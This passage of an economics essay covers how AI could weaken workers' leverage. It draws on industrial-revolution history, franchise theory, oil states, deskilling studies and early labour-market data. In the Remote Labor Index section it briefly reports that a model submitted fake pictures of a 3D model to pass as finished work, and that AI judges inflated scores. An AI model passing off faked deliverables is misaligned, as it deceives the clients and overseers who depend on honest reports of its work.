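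People can also learn new trades, though this helps only while machines can't learn them too. The United States still has several million horses, but people keep them mostly for riding and sport, so a horse's welfare depends on how much its owner likes it.

### Engels' pause

Friedrich Engels complained in 1845 that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of their workers. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, finds that he was largely right about the period he described. Between 1780 and 1840, output per British worker rose by 46%, but the average real wage (the wage adjusted for prices) rose by only 12%. Profits rose from about 20% of national income to over 40% by the middle of the nineteenth century. Between 1840 and 1900, however, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

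Other historians dispute these figures. *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) recalculates the rise in output and compares several estimates of the rise in wages, including those of Charles Feinstein, Gregory Clark, and Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf.

| Britain, 1780 to 1840 | Increase |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, according to Allen | 46% |
| Output per worker, according to Crafts | 39% |
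| Real wages, according to Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wages, using Allen's own price index | 18% |
| Real wages, according to Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages, according to Clark | 47% |

The estimates differ partly because the records are poor. Most older series start from a day's pay and guess how many days people worked. *Unreal wages?*, by Humphries and Weisdorf, instead uses the pay of workers hired by the year, and concludes that the older method understates incomes during the Industrial Revolution. *Predictive Modeling the Past* (Paker, Stephenson and Wallis, 2025) notes that the largest collection of English wage records contains, on average, only thirteen observations of labourers' pay per year, and that the mid-eighteenth century is among the periods with the fewest.

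Crafts keeps the pessimistic wage figures but still doubts that owners gained at workers' expense. Factory goods such as cotton cloth were getting cheaper compared with the things workers spent most of their wages on. Wages therefore lagged behind output when adjusted for the prices workers paid, but by 1830 they had roughly kept up when adjusted for the prices of what Britain produced. The second measure tracks labour's share of national income, which rose slightly, from about 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860. The share going to profits also rose, at the expense of landowners. Crafts thinks economists should look elsewhere for an example of machines sharply reducing labour's share.

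An average can also conceal severe losses in one trade. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) describes the handloom weavers, who made cloth at home. Spinning machines at first made them prosperous, because yarn became cheap and plentiful but still had to be woven by hand. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early eighteenth century and 300 by about 1795. Then power looms began to do the weaving too, and a handloom weaver's weekly pay fell from 20 shillings in 1806 to just over eight in 1820. Around 240,000 people were still handloom weavers in 1820, because factories had only about 11,000 weaving jobs and other trades offered few openings.

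The hand-spinners had already lost their work. Hand-spinning had employed nearly one in six women and children, according to research by Benjamin Schneider described in the Financial Times' *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?* The new machines created other jobs, but often for other people, and many of the women found only seasonal farm work or no work at all.

### Why wages rose in the end

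Allen explains both the pause and its end by a shortage of capital. New inventions let each worker produce more, but only with enough machines, buildings and housing. Capital was scarce, so its owners earned high profits. They saved about a fifth of those profits, while workers on average saved nothing. By the middle of the century, the owners had built up enough capital to match the new technology, and wages began to rise with output. Population growth had made the shortage worse, because every extra worker needed equipment and somewhere to live. When Allen removes population growth from his model, the pause almost disappears.

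Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on new kinds of work and on workers' power. Railways and heavy industry created jobs in repair, design and clerical work that had hardly existed before. More workers could vote, and unions could bargain for a share of the gains. Other historians emphasise emigration and cheap American grain, which Allen treats as helpful but secondary.

Allen's explanation fits the start of the rise better, because real wages began to grow around 1840, when very few workers could vote. But after 1860 wages grew faster than output per worker, as one would expect if votes and unions were helping. Each explanation could be right about a different part of the century.

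Neither is very reassuring if AI can do practically all work. In Allen's model, capital and labour are very poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.2. Extra machines were almost useless without people to work with them, so the owners' savings eventually raised wages. If machines could do every task, including the new kinds of work, owners would spend the same savings on more machines.

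In 1819 the economist David Ricardo told Parliament that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. By 1821 he had changed his mind, probably in part because of the weavers' troubles, and he wrote in a letter that if machines could do all the work, "there would be no demand for labor".

### Votes and the threat of revolt

The weavers' anger fed demands for political reform. In August 1819, perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to call for it, and the authorities broke up the meeting by force in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre. Fewer than one British man in ten could vote at the time. Parliament gave the vote to much of the middle class in 1832 and to many urban workers in 1867, and roughly doubled the electorate again in 1884.

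Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that a rich minority gave votes to people who were likely to tax it because it feared a revolution and couldn't prevent one with promises alone.

In their model, a revolution leaves each poor person with μY/λ a year, where Y is the country's income per person, μ is the fraction of the economy that survives the revolution and λ is the fraction of the population that is poor. Suppose a country has 100 people and an income of 1,000, so Y is 10. If 80 of the people are poor and half the economy survives, a revolution gives each of them 6.25 a year. They now earn 4 each, and the rich offer them another 4 each not to revolt.

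The rich will pay only while the poor can threaten a revolt, so the value of the offer depends on how often they can. If the poor can organise a revolt in only one year out of ten, they can expect an average of 4.4 a year and would do better to revolt now. If they can organise one in nine years out of ten, they can expect 7.6 and will accept the offer. The vote solves the problem in both cases because it lets the poor tax the rich every year and collect the full 8.

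Germany had the strongest socialist party in nineteenth-century Europe, yet its workers got a welfare state decades before they got a government answerable to parliament. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that the constant threat of revolution made promises of benefits believable, so the elite could keep its power.

Politicians sometimes described their motives in similar terms. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the 1832 reform, said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Riots in London's Hyde Park preceded the reform of 1867. *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, a 2015 paper by Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck, found that places close to the farm riots of 1830–31 were more likely to elect supporters of reform. The new voters also changed policy. British taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, and the share of ten-year-olds in school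 rose from 40% to 100% between 1870 and 1900.

One rival explanation is that the elite's values changed. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that Enlightenment ideas had spread across Europe by the early nineteenth century, but Sweden and Germany became fully democratic only amid the unrest at the end of the First World War. Another explanation is that parties were competing for new supporters. Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives passed the 1867 reform, which added far more voters in the towns, where they were weak, than in the countryside, and they lost the next election. The loss doesn't rule out this explanation, because politicians often misjudge what will win them votes. A third explanation is that the middle classes wanted allies against the rich, though most middle-class politicians in Britain seem to have feared working-class voters.

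Acemoglu and Robinson accept that women's suffrage fits the theory badly. British suffragettes bombed railway stations and cut telegraph lines, but they were never likely to overthrow the state, and Acemoglu and Robinson think changing values mattered more. They add that votes for women did not threaten to move much money from rich to poor. People who lived on income from AI would be asking for a great deal of money, so the example is only partly encouraging.

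The threat in this theory comes from people's ability to revolt, which they can keep after losing their jobs. An army of machines could take that ability away. The poor would then gain nothing by revolting, as in the model when μ is zero, and the rich would pay no tax and share no power. But the model is about winning the vote, and most people in democracies already have it. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can take the vote back, because doing so is hard once parties have formed. Whether it would still be hard with automated police is the main uncertainty about AI, and the history of how people won the vote can't resolve it.

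### Armies and taxes on the rich

Governments have also needed people to fight. *Taxing the Rich* (2016), by the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, compares top tax rates on income and inheritance in twenty countries over two centuries. Wars fought by mass armies usually led to very high taxes on the rich, but giving poorer people the vote usually did not. The top rate of US income tax, for example, rose from 7% in 1913 to 77% in 1918, while rates rose much less in countries that stayed out of the First World War.

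Scheve and Stasavage attribute this to arguments about fairness. Governments were conscripting ordinary men, while many rich people stayed at home and some profited from the war. People who demanded a "conscription of wealth" could therefore argue that higher taxes on the rich only evened out the sacrifice.

The cost of war doesn't explain why governments singled out the rich, because they could have raised more of the money from everyone else. Fear of revolution after 1917 and the growth of left-wing parties might explain it, but both arrived at about the same time as the mass armies, so their effects are hard to separate from those of the armies.

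Which explanation is right affects what to expect from AI. If the rich paid because governments needed soldiers, they would have less reason to pay once machines did the fighting. If they paid because the public thought it fair, people who lost their jobs to AI might have an equally strong case for compensation. Scheve and Stasavage are not optimistic about this, because modern wars require much less of most citizens. In a 2014 paper with Massimiliano Onorato, they argue that railways made mass armies possible by moving and feeding them, and that precision weapons later made such armies less useful. So armies were shrinking for technical reasons well before anyone could replace soldiers with AI.

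### Oil and democracy

Drago and Laine's fear that AI income will free governments from depending on their citizens draws on research about oil. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for differences in income, religion and region.

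Ross tested three explanations for this and found some support for each. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support, they can spend more on police and soldiers, and their people are slower to move into the industrial and service jobs that often help them organise. AI could reproduce the first two effects directly, and it would go further than the third by removing existing jobs.

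*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, challenged the finding. Comparing countries can mislead, because a country may have been a dictatorship long before anyone found oil there. Haber and Menaldo instead followed countries over time, in some cases from 1800, and tested whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. They also compared oil producers with similar countries that had no oil. They found no general tendency for resource reliance to lead to dictatorship, and in some tests greater reliance was associated with more democracy.

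Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that two centuries were too long to treat as one period. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then took over the industry and received far more of the money. Using Haber and Menaldo's own data, Andersen and Ross found that oil did make dictatorships less likely to become democracies after about 1980.

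Haber and Menaldo's method accounts better for how countries already differed before they had oil, but Andersen and Ross have a good reason for separating the periods, since a government can't use money it doesn't receive. Their result also suggests that oil does more to keep existing dictators in power than to destroy democracies. For AI, this means the danger may be greatest in countries whose people already have little say.

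### Norway and the Gulf

Norway seems to support this. All Norwegian men could vote by 1898 and women by 1913, long before the first big oil field was discovered in 1969. By then the country had an independent civil service, strong unions and parties used to losing elections. Politicians had to argue in public about who would control the oil, and they put much of it under public ownership. Norway remained one of the world's most democratic countries.

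In Venezuela, by contrast, the oil industry grew up under a dictator in the 1920s, and competitive elections became established only after 1958. Democracy lasted about four decades before Hugo Chávez and his successor dismantled it, with the help of oil money for much of that time. Two cases are too few to prove that having democracy before oil made the difference, and Norway was also richer and more equal than Venezuela when its oil arrived. But the comparison is some reason to secure control over AI income before that income becomes large.

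Norway is a much weaker test of what happens when people aren't needed, because its democracy survived an oil windfall while workers still had bargaining power. Most Norwegian adults work and pay taxes, and the country would stop if they all went on strike.

The small Gulf monarchies are closer to that situation. Their citizens live comfortably but depend on rulers they can't remove. In Qatar, foreigners make up more than nine-tenths of the workforce, so the economy could keep running without most of its citizens' labour. The state provides citizens with well-paid public jobs, healthcare and other benefits, but they have little control over the government. Kuwait had an elected parliament with real influence until the emir dissolved it in May 2024 and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

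The rulers have reasons to look after their citizens. Citizens share family and tribal ties with the ruling families, and some of them staff the army and police. The owners of an AI system might have neither reason to care about the public.

### Being needed without having power

Qatar's economy would stop without migrant workers, but they have few political rights and the state can deport them. Planters in the American South likewise depended on enslaved people and used violence to stop them from withholding their work. Being needed gives people power only if they can refuse to work and survive the consequences. Britain's early factory workers were also needed, but they waited decades for higher wages and longer for the vote.

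Being economically needed has never guaranteed a group political power, and women's suffrage suggests that a group can gain power without posing much of a threat. This weakens the argument that people would automatically lose their rights along with their jobs, but it doesn't show that those rights would be safe. The women who won the vote lived in countries that depended on ordinary people, including women, to work, pay taxes and support wars. Although some groups have lacked one kind of leverage, there is no known democracy in which nearly everyone lacked every kind.

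Earlier machines could not create such a case because each replaced only part of what people do. A tractor replaced the horse but still needed a driver, and people had to design, build and repair it. Even an oil state that hardly needs its own citizens depends on people in other countries, who make its cars, medicines and weapons and whose need for fuel makes its oil valuable.

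## Experiments on what AI does to skill and judgement

People who work with AI may lose the knowledge they need to question it or take over from it. This happens to governments in Sahoo's simulation. Studies of real students, programmers and doctors provide some evidence of this, though none lasted more than a few years.

Losing a skill is different from deferring to a machine or losing authority. For example, a doctor may search the bowel for growths with a camera while AI software marks suspicious spots on her screen. If, with the software off, she misses growths she would once have found, she has lost a skill. If she could still find them but doesn't look properly because the software marks nothing, she is deferring to it. If the hospital stops her from overruling the software, she has lost authority, however skilled she is. Experiments mainly measure skill and deference, because authority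 depends on employers and laws, which researchers can't easily vary.

### Learning with AI

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on AI tutoring with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. The researchers randomly assigned about fifty classes to practise maths in one of three ways. Some students had only their books and notes. Others could also use either an ordinary chatbot that ran on GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, or a tutoring version that gave hints but held back the answer. All the students then took a test without AI.

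| Compared with students who had no AI | Practice problems solved | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Tutoring chatbot | 127% more | About the same |

Bastani and colleagues think students used the ordinary chatbot as a crutch. According to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*, those students didn't realise they had learned less, and students with the tutor wrongly thought they had done better on the test.

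The tutoring version also had the correct solutions, while the ordinary chatbot often made mistakes, so the tutoring version's better results may be partly due to accuracy as well as hints. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that the experiment covered only four 90-minute sessions at one school. The students took the tests soon after the practice, so the experiment can't show whether they caught up later.

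In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a trial at Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 working programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete tasks with a Python library (a package of ready-made code) that they hadn't used before. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

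The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill that someone supervising an AI programmer would need. But programmers who asked the assistant to explain its code or the ideas behind it learned well, and did much better on the quiz than those who let it do everything. This comparison is weaker evidence, because the programmers chose how to use the assistant, and the more curious ones might have learned more anyway.

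The students and programmers in these two experiments failed to gain a new skill, while none lost one they already had. Failing to learn may matter more in the long run. Employers can rely for years on people who learned their trade before AI, but the people who eventually replace them will have learned it with AI.

### When doctors switch the software off

The best evidence on losing an existing skill comes from colonoscopy, the bowel examination described above. The main measure of a colonoscopist's quality is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. AI usually raises this share while doctors are using it. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it.

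Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared how often doctors found adenomas without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The study was observational, using records rather than randomly assigning doctors to use AI or avoid it. Four Polish clinics had introduced AI in late 2021 but still did some colonoscopies without it. In the three months before the introduction, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI.

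The patients in the two periods may have differed. There were more men in the second period, and men are more likely to have adenomas, which makes the fall harder to attribute to differences between patients. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for this and for age, but other differences could remain. Zhou also points out that they didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. The average number of adenomas per examination fell too, but not by enough to rule out chance.

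A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
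|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors seem to have kept some of their gain, but it disappears after adjustment for differences between patients. AI made no clear difference to the experienced doctors at any stage.

This trial wasn't randomised either, and it could have missed a loss of skill among the beginners. By the last stage they were on average 17 months further into the study, so ordinary practice might have made up for any harm from AI. Three of them also did at most 25 examinations in that stage. The experienced doctors were unlikely to become dependent on the software because it didn't help them.

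Both studies could still be right, because the Polish doctors were using AI on other patients at the time, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. They also cite an experiment where doctors' eyes moved over less of the screen when the AI was on. If the Polish doctors carried that habit over to patients they examined without it, they had got used to deferring to the AI rather than forgotten how to do the work.

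Other studies have found gains. In a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, doctors kept up their detection rates without AI, and those who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the study reassuring. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later did better on their own than those who trained without it. But that study looked back at the records of only six doctors, who may have differed in talent or teaching. Direct evidence that AI erodes doctors' skills is scarce outside the Polish study. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study that showed it.

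These results are mildly encouraging, but colonoscopy is a favourable case. The doctor still steers the camera, examines the bowel and removes the growths, so she practises most of the job every day. Someone who only approves an AI system's decisions gets much less practice. No trial has followed such people for years and then had them do the work themselves.

### Whether a person improves the AI's decision

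Keeping a skill is of limited use for directing an AI that is much better at the task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The combination tended to lose accuracy when people made decisions and did better when they created something, such as text or images, though only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks.

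Whether people and AI together did better than either alone depended heavily on which was more accurate to begin with. In an experiment on identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. In another on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, AI alone 73% and the two together 69%, so people would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave them.

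Simple arithmetic shows why it gets harder to help as AI improves. Let *a* be the share of cases the AI gets right, *c* the share of its mistakes that a reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of its right answers that she changes to wrong ones. She improves the result only if

c × (1 − a) > w × a

Suppose she corrects half the AI's mistakes, which would be impressive if the AI were better than she is. The table shows what happens in 1,000 cases.

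| AI's accuracy | Mistakes she corrects | Right answers she can spoil before she does more harm than good |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 150 of 300 | 150 of 700 (21%) |
| 90% | 50 of 100 | 50 of 900 (about 6%) |
| 99% | 5 of 10 | 5 of 990 (0.5%) |

With the most accurate AI, she has to leave almost all of the 990 right answers alone, because wrongly changing six of them would outweigh the five mistakes she corrects. She also has to stay alert when only about one case in a hundred contains a mistake. If she always defers to the AI, she neither improves nor worsens its accuracy.

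People can still help if they and the AI make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of some 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups of doctors and AI models did better than groups of either kind, because one side was often right where the other was wrong. The doctors reach their own answers before anyone combines them, rather than reviewing the AI's. This is a good reason to keep doctors who can diagnose without AI. But the benefit will shrink if AI makes fewer of the mistakes that people would avoid.

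In some medical tests, AI is far ahead of doctors. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) reports that an older OpenAI model, o1, outperformed doctors on a range of diagnostic tasks, including real emergency cases. Microsoft published a larger comparison in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for general physicians. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians 47%. Lapid's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) notes that the physicians could use textbooks and the internet.

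*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test on the hard cases. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient and can then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis. A second AI model holds the patient's file and reveals a finding only in reply to a specific question. If the doctor or AI orders a test that isn't in the file, this model makes up a plausible result, so that a missing result doesn't give away the answer. A third model marks the diagnosis.

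MAI-DxO makes one language model play a panel of five doctors, including one who argues against the leading diagnosis and one who watches the cost. The 2025 version diagnosed 80% of cases correctly, and tests and visits cost about $2,400 per case. Without the panel, the same model diagnosed 79% correctly at about $7,850 per case. So the panel mainly saved money, and the accuracy came from a general-purpose model that anyone could buy.

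Generalists rarely have to solve such unusual cases alone, because they can refer patients to a specialist. The emergency cases are therefore a fairer comparison, and the AI's lead there was still large. But the doctors worked without AI, so we can't tell from these scores whether a doctor who saw the AI's answer would improve it, though Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest she might well make it worse.

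### What a simulated patient leaves out

Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, said of older multiple-choice tests that "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary". The simulated cases are much closer to real practice, but they still begin with a short summary, and the simulated patient answers every clear question in clinical language. A real patient may be frightened, hide how much he drinks or refuse a biopsy. Caring for him includes winning his trust and finding out which risks he is willing to take. The test doesn't measure this, so a high score doesn't show how well AI would do it.

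Nobody has to answer for a mistake in a simulation either. When a hospital misses a cancer, someone has to tell the family, remedy what they can and perhaps face a court. That person could be a doctor, but the law could also make the hospital or the AI's maker pay, so the need for someone to take responsibility doesn't guarantee that a doctor will keep control. A doctor who has to sign for decisions that she can't improve and isn't expected to change takes the blame without any real authority.

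One way to avoid this is to divide the work. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes an editorial in which the physician Eric Topol and the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar argue that radiologists and AI should have clearly separate roles, because doctors who share each decision with AI are "stuck between distrust and dependence". Under one such arrangement, AI reads some scans alone and radiologists read the rest. The radiologists would keep real authority over their own cases and get enough practice to stay good at them. But as AI improved, a hospital that cared only about accuracy would give it more of the scans, even if no radiologist had lost any skill. Laws that require human oversight could slow this down, but they can more easily require a person to be present than ensure that the person's judgement is useful.

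## What AI is doing to jobs and decisions so far

Diagnosis is one step in a doctor's job, and AI could do many such steps very well without being able to finish a whole job. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, therefore tested AI on 240 whole projects that human professionals had already completed. Most came from freelancers on the website Upwork. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, video production and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

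An AI agent, a system that carries out a series of steps on its own, gets the same brief and files as the freelancer. Three people compare the two results and vote on whether the AI's version meets the brief as well as the freelancer's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score is the percentage of projects that pass. Unfinished work gets no credit, whether it is a nearly complete project or eight seconds of an eight-minute video.

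In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, did acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. Those projects were cheaper than average, making up only 1.2% of the total value. Evaluators found that almost half of all the agents' submissions were of poor quality, more than a third were incomplete and about one in six had corrupted files.

The record rose to 4.2% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then to 16.1% with Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the July results, attributes the jump partly to a second agent that played a demanding client, opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent faulty work back. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on each project. At that limit, a client would save little on a $200 job. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21%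 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

AI can now do about two in five of these projects as well as a professional, and a freelancer has no leverage over a client whose project is one of them. But the client doesn't know in advance which ones AI will get right, so somebody has to check the work, and AI is bad at checking. When researchers tried AI judges in July, the judges gave GPT-5.5 nearly three times the score that human evaluators did. In one project GPT-5.5 had submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, which a judge could detect only by opening the model. A person is still needed to check for now, although one checker can replace many freelancers. The human evaluators took only 11 minutes per project on average, though they had a professional's version to compare against.

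The index also leaves out physical work, teamwork and any job that involves talking to the client. That may help explain why models did worse in a test by the research organisation Epoch AI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks its researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, but 25% for writing the code that delivers finished models to users. Researchers decide which tasks to hand over, so the agents would probably do worse on a random sample of the work.

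The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI's real costs are presumably lower, but it would hardly spend that much on top of each researcher's salary unless people still added something. These researchers choose the problems and take over when an agent fails, so they aren't appendages of either kind.

### Jobs for young people

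If employers were replacing people with AI, the jobs that AI can do should be disappearing faster than other jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for this pattern in the records of ADP, which handles payroll for American employers. They followed the same firms, with 3.5 to 5 million workers, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using GPT-4's ratings of how far language models could take over or speed up each task.

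From ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. The exposed occupations ended up with about 19% fewer young workers than they would have had if they had kept pace with the others.

Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall, and total employment at these firms grew by about 6%. Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing those they had. Base pay hardly changed, although in economic models, cheap AI pushes down wages. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of people's use of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to separate occupations in which AI mostly does tasks for people from those in which it mostly helps people do them. Young people's employment fell only in the first group.

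These comparisons don't prove that AI caused the shortfall. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and graduates may be struggling for other reasons. Young people's employment grew by 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, but adjusting for education halves the difference. Employment trends in the two groups already differed somewhat before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. The gap is also larger in ADP's records, which overrepresent big firms and exposed jobs, than in national surveys.

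The American think tank EIG (2026) considers the AI explanation flawed. One alternative is that higher interest rates hurt the industries that employ many young graduates. But the gap has kept widening long after rates peaked. It is also hard to see why high rates would hurt a 23-year-old programmer but not a 40-year-old one, or why they would do so mainly where AI automates tasks. According to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, other researchers have found similar declines in the hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain. AI probably explains part of the gap, but nobody knows how much.

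The Banque de France reached a partly similar result in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026). It found that since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations more exposed to AI than in less exposed ones. It found no discernible fall in total headcount.

AI has not changed French firms much yet. In a survey of some 7,000 firms, Genre and Parpais (2026) found that 67% of those with at least 20 employees use generative AI, but only 31% of the users have seen any gain in productivity. Managers in the survey expect AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. The DG Trésor, the French Treasury, thinks studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on jobs, because firms have used it too little and for too short a time.

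According to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026), Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, because the hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

An earlier Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), compared employment in different occupations between November 2022 and December 2025. According to a summary by redim.ca, an immigration website, employment generally grew whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. Employment also grew among programmers aged 30 to 49, but it stagnated among those under 30.

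| | What researchers compared | Young people in exposed occupations | Workers as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Number of people employed | 19% fewer than if they had kept pace | No widespread job losses |
| France | Permanent hiring | Hiring fell more than elsewhere | No discernible fall in headcount |
| Canada | Hiring | Hiring fell, but it fell elsewhere too | No broad evidence that AI substantially cut hiring |

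The three results conflict less than they seem to. Each compares jobs exposed to AI with jobs that AI can't do, so each depends on what happened to the second group. In the American data, the number of young people in exposed jobs fell by 11% while other jobs grew by 10%, which left exposed jobs 19% below where they would have been had they grown at the same rate. If another country had the same 11% fall, but a weak economy cut its other jobs by 8%, the shortfall would be only 3%. AI could still have had the same effect in both countries, or no effect in either.

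*The Weakest Link* (Royer and Tapp, 2026), a report from the Centre for the Study of Living Standards, finds that Canada's slowing economy explains part of the trouble people have had finding work, which is concentrated among teenagers. By mid-2026, more than 20% of 15- to 19-year-olds looking for work couldn't find it. Few of them would have been programmers or accountants, so AI is an unlikely cause. Yet the Bank of Canada finds that unemployed people in occupations exposed to AI have had more trouble getting hired since 2019, while workers in those occupations leave or lose their jobs about as often as others. This resembles the American pattern, though it began before ChatGPT was released.

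The studies also measure different things. Hiring changes sooner than employment, because a firm that stops recruiting still has its existing staff. The French figures cover permanent contracts, so they would not show a shift towards temporary ones.

There is no evidence from any of the three countries that employers no longer need people in general. But a graduate whom nobody hires isn't attached to a machine, and she can't strike because she has no job. If AI is the reason nobody hires her, it has left her in a worse bargaining position than the mill hand and without the experience that made older workers hard to replace.

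### The labour share

According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, workers received 53.8% of the output of American businesses in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The figure excludes farms and government, which is one reason it is lower than the 60% economists often quote for the whole economy.

AI can't have caused most of this decline. On the same measure, the labour share fell from about 63% in 2000 to about 57% in 2016, years before companies could use a chatbot in place of a graduate. Economists have blamed foreign competition, weaker unions, older kinds of automation and the growth of a few very profitable companies.

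The job losses that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found are also too small to show up clearly in the labour share. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of their sample, and a little over half of them worked in exposed occupations in 2022. An 11% fall in employment among those exposed young workers removes at most 0.6% of all jobs. Even if output stayed the same and owners kept all the wages they saved, the labour share would fall by about 0.3 percentage points, which is within its normal quarterly movement. AI could also lower the share by raising the profits of chipmakers and AI companies, but that effect is hard to separate from other causes of higher profits.

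So the record low is consistent with the theory that AI will reduce labour's share, but it is very weak evidence for it. Stronger evidence would be a fall that was concentrated in the industries that use AI most and lasted through both booms and recessions.

### More code, but not much more software

AI can do a large part of a job without making the worker unnecessary. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found this among more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. The study compared each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows the estimated effect of using all three generations of tools: software that completes a line of code, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

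| What programmers produced | Amount compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as much |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

AI speeds up the writing, but people still have to review the code, decide what belongs in the product and prepare it for users. From this pattern, Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage, so code is a very poor replacement for reviewers. If the two have equal weight in a stage's output Y, a simple version of the formula is

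Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

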